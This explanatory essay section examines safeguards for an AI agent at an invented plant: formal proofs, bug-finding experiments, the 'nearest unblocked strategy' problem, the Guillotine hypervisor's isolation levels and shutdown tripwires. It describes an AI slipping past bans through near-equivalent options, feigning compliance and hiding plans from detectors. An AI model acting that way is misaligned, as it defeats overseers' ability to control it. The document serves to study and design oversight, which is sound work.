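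There is also evidence that proofs can be useful on physical machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs removed many of the ways an attacker could have taken control of the helicopter, though they did not guarantee that it was safe to fly. Ammann also wants monitors to compare new observations with the mathematical model during operation. On the invented plant, this could reveal the slow valve during an ordinary closure at a low level.

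An owner also needs to know that the proof describes the plant as built. Ammann lists this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations. If a contractor replaces a valve or adds a pipe, the original supplier's certificate may no longer apply, and the checker can't detect this from the proof alone. Owners would need to inspect the equipment after each change and renew the proof if the model had changed.

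### Cheap proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, the cost of proofs was a separate objection. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

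Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way and proved the corrected code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a modelled version of the Linux operating system.

This result makes it realistic for a plant to verify its monitor's code, such as the part that reads incoming commands. It does much less to help the owners decide what the monitor should enforce. The fuzz tests had already shown which parts of each library to check, and nearly everybody agrees that software shouldn't crash, but there is no comparable agreement on what counts as excess computing. If nobody had updated the allowlist after the owners lent pump 17 to the neighbour, a monitor with perfect code would still let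 the agent start the pump.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from September 2026, describes turning a famously long proof into a form that a computer can check. The theorem fits on one line, and the researchers could compare the statement they had proved with an agreed version in a shared library. A plant's owners can't check their definition of "safe" this way, because there is no agreed version.

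A later experiment by Anthropic measured how much a written rule helps a model find bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. In some trials the model received the rule, and in others it had to infer it from the code.

| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
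|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs by code review without the rules. Some models could recall many of the older bugs from training, which may have inflated the scores. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, so models seem to be getting better at working out unwritten rules. They may also be able to help owners draft a specification. However, source code contains many clues to its own rules, whereas a model could not learn from a pump's control program that the pump is on loan.

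A proof's guarantee also depends on the software beneath the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes a programmer's tests of a compression program that had been verified in the proof language Lean. The tests revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program needs in order to run. A plant that ran a verified monitor on an unverified operating system would be exposed to the same kind of error.

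### The nearest option that a ban leaves open

Another argument, from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, concerns an AI that rates some option X as the best way to reach its goal. If its designers add a penalty that covers X, the AI's next choice may be X′, the most similar option that escapes the penalty. X′ may be just as harmful, so the designers add another penalty, and the problem recurs whenever the AI gains new options.

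*Nearest unblocked strategy* says to expect this problem when the AI is searching for ways to reach a goal, the setting is too complex for anyone to describe all the similar options, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is reliable because people can check that no other square is equivalent to it. In the real world, a ban on one harmful drug may leave another with the same effect. Companies often switch to a similar legal practice when a law forbids a profitable one and they expect no penalty for obeying only its letter.

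The address check at the invented plant is closer to the noughts and crosses example, because the monitor can compare any address with all 40 entries. The rule "Do not acquire excess computing" is closer to the drug example. If the owners ban rented servers, an agent that wants a bigger simulation may order the simulation from an engineering supplier. The agent needn't be hostile or especially capable to do this, since an employee with a tight computing budget might do the same.

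Many people conclude from this argument that rules alone will fail and that the agent must have the right aims. An agent that wanted to respect the owners' intentions would ask before ordering the simulation. The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI could learn such intentions from the bans. A cleaning robot told not to break white vases, and then blue ones and red ones, could infer that it shouldn't break any.

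According to the discussion below the post, learning systems tend to favour simple explanations, which helps when the intended rule is simpler than a list of exceptions. But if people reward the AI by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may be simpler than the values behind their decisions. The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

Good aims would make a monitor's job easier, but an owner can't confirm by inspection that an agent has them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an AI may not adopt its goals as intended even when its designers specify them correctly. The evidence so far also doesn't show that bans are useless. In the simulations by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, a simple planning program usually found a permitted way to finish the job when the monitor gave reasons for its refusals. The nearest permitted option was harmless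 in those simulations because the rules covered the harmful ones and the program had no aims beyond the task.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* favours restricting an AI to approved strategies over banning specific ones. For monitors, that supports an allowlist of commands for each machine and a rule that holds unfamiliar orders for a person to review. The agent still needs good aims, since it can misuse the commands the list permits.

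### Isolation and physical disconnection

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) assume that training may not produce the right aims and that an AI may only appear to comply. They propose a hypervisor, software that runs another program in an isolated environment, and special hardware to support it. The AI and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores, and the AI has no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. Every request to use a network, a storage device or industrial equipment goes through the hypervisor, which can refuse it.

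The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It works through the monitored connections |
| Probation | It has fewer connections or closer logging |
| Severed | It loses all connections but stays powered so that people can examine it |
| Offline | Switches cut its power and disconnect its cables, reversibly |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged and need replacing |
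| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware |

Seven administrators control the AI's isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. An AI that had won over four of them therefore could not free itself or stop the other three from cutting it off. The control console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and the AI goes offline if these stop.

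Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, summarises the motivation for the hypervisor by saying that many AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement. One reader replied that people can't even secure computers against human hackers. That is a fair objection to relying on any single layer of protection, and Mickens and colleagues include physical switches because the software might fail. They acknowledge that their discussion of threats from artificial general intelligence is speculative.

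A larger gap is that Guillotine needs a detector to decide when the AI is misbehaving, and the proposal treats this detector as a black box. If an agent's harmful plan looks ordinary to the detector and the administrators, the isolation stays at the standard level. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) raises the same problem for tripwires in general, since people may not know what to look for, especially if the AI wants to avoid detection. Permanent separation avoids this problem because an agent with no connection to the safety instrumented system can't reprogram it directly, even if no one notices that it wants to.

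A plant would also have to adapt the upper levels. Taking the agent offline leaves the tank's inlet open, so the PLC must detect the missing heartbeat and close the valve itself. If the PLC waits one minute and the shield fails just before sending the close command, 2 more cubic metres would enter the tank, so the threshold would have to drop from 85 to 83. The plant also could not use immolation by fire next to a tank of solvent.

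Complete isolation would make the agent useless, as Conitzer notes, because an AI has to affect the world to do any work. Even one that can only send text might persuade people to act for it. Conitzer explores the unusual alternative of making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The designers would put an off switch behind a deliberately weak barrier, so that an AI with dangerous new abilities would use them to switch itself off. The idea depends on successfully training the AI to have that goal, and on designing the barrier so that any dangerous ability would be enough to get past it.

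Conitzer also warns that people may come to depend on such an AI before it finds the switch. If nobody else at a plant can still run the process, the administrators may hesitate to vote to disconnect the AI.
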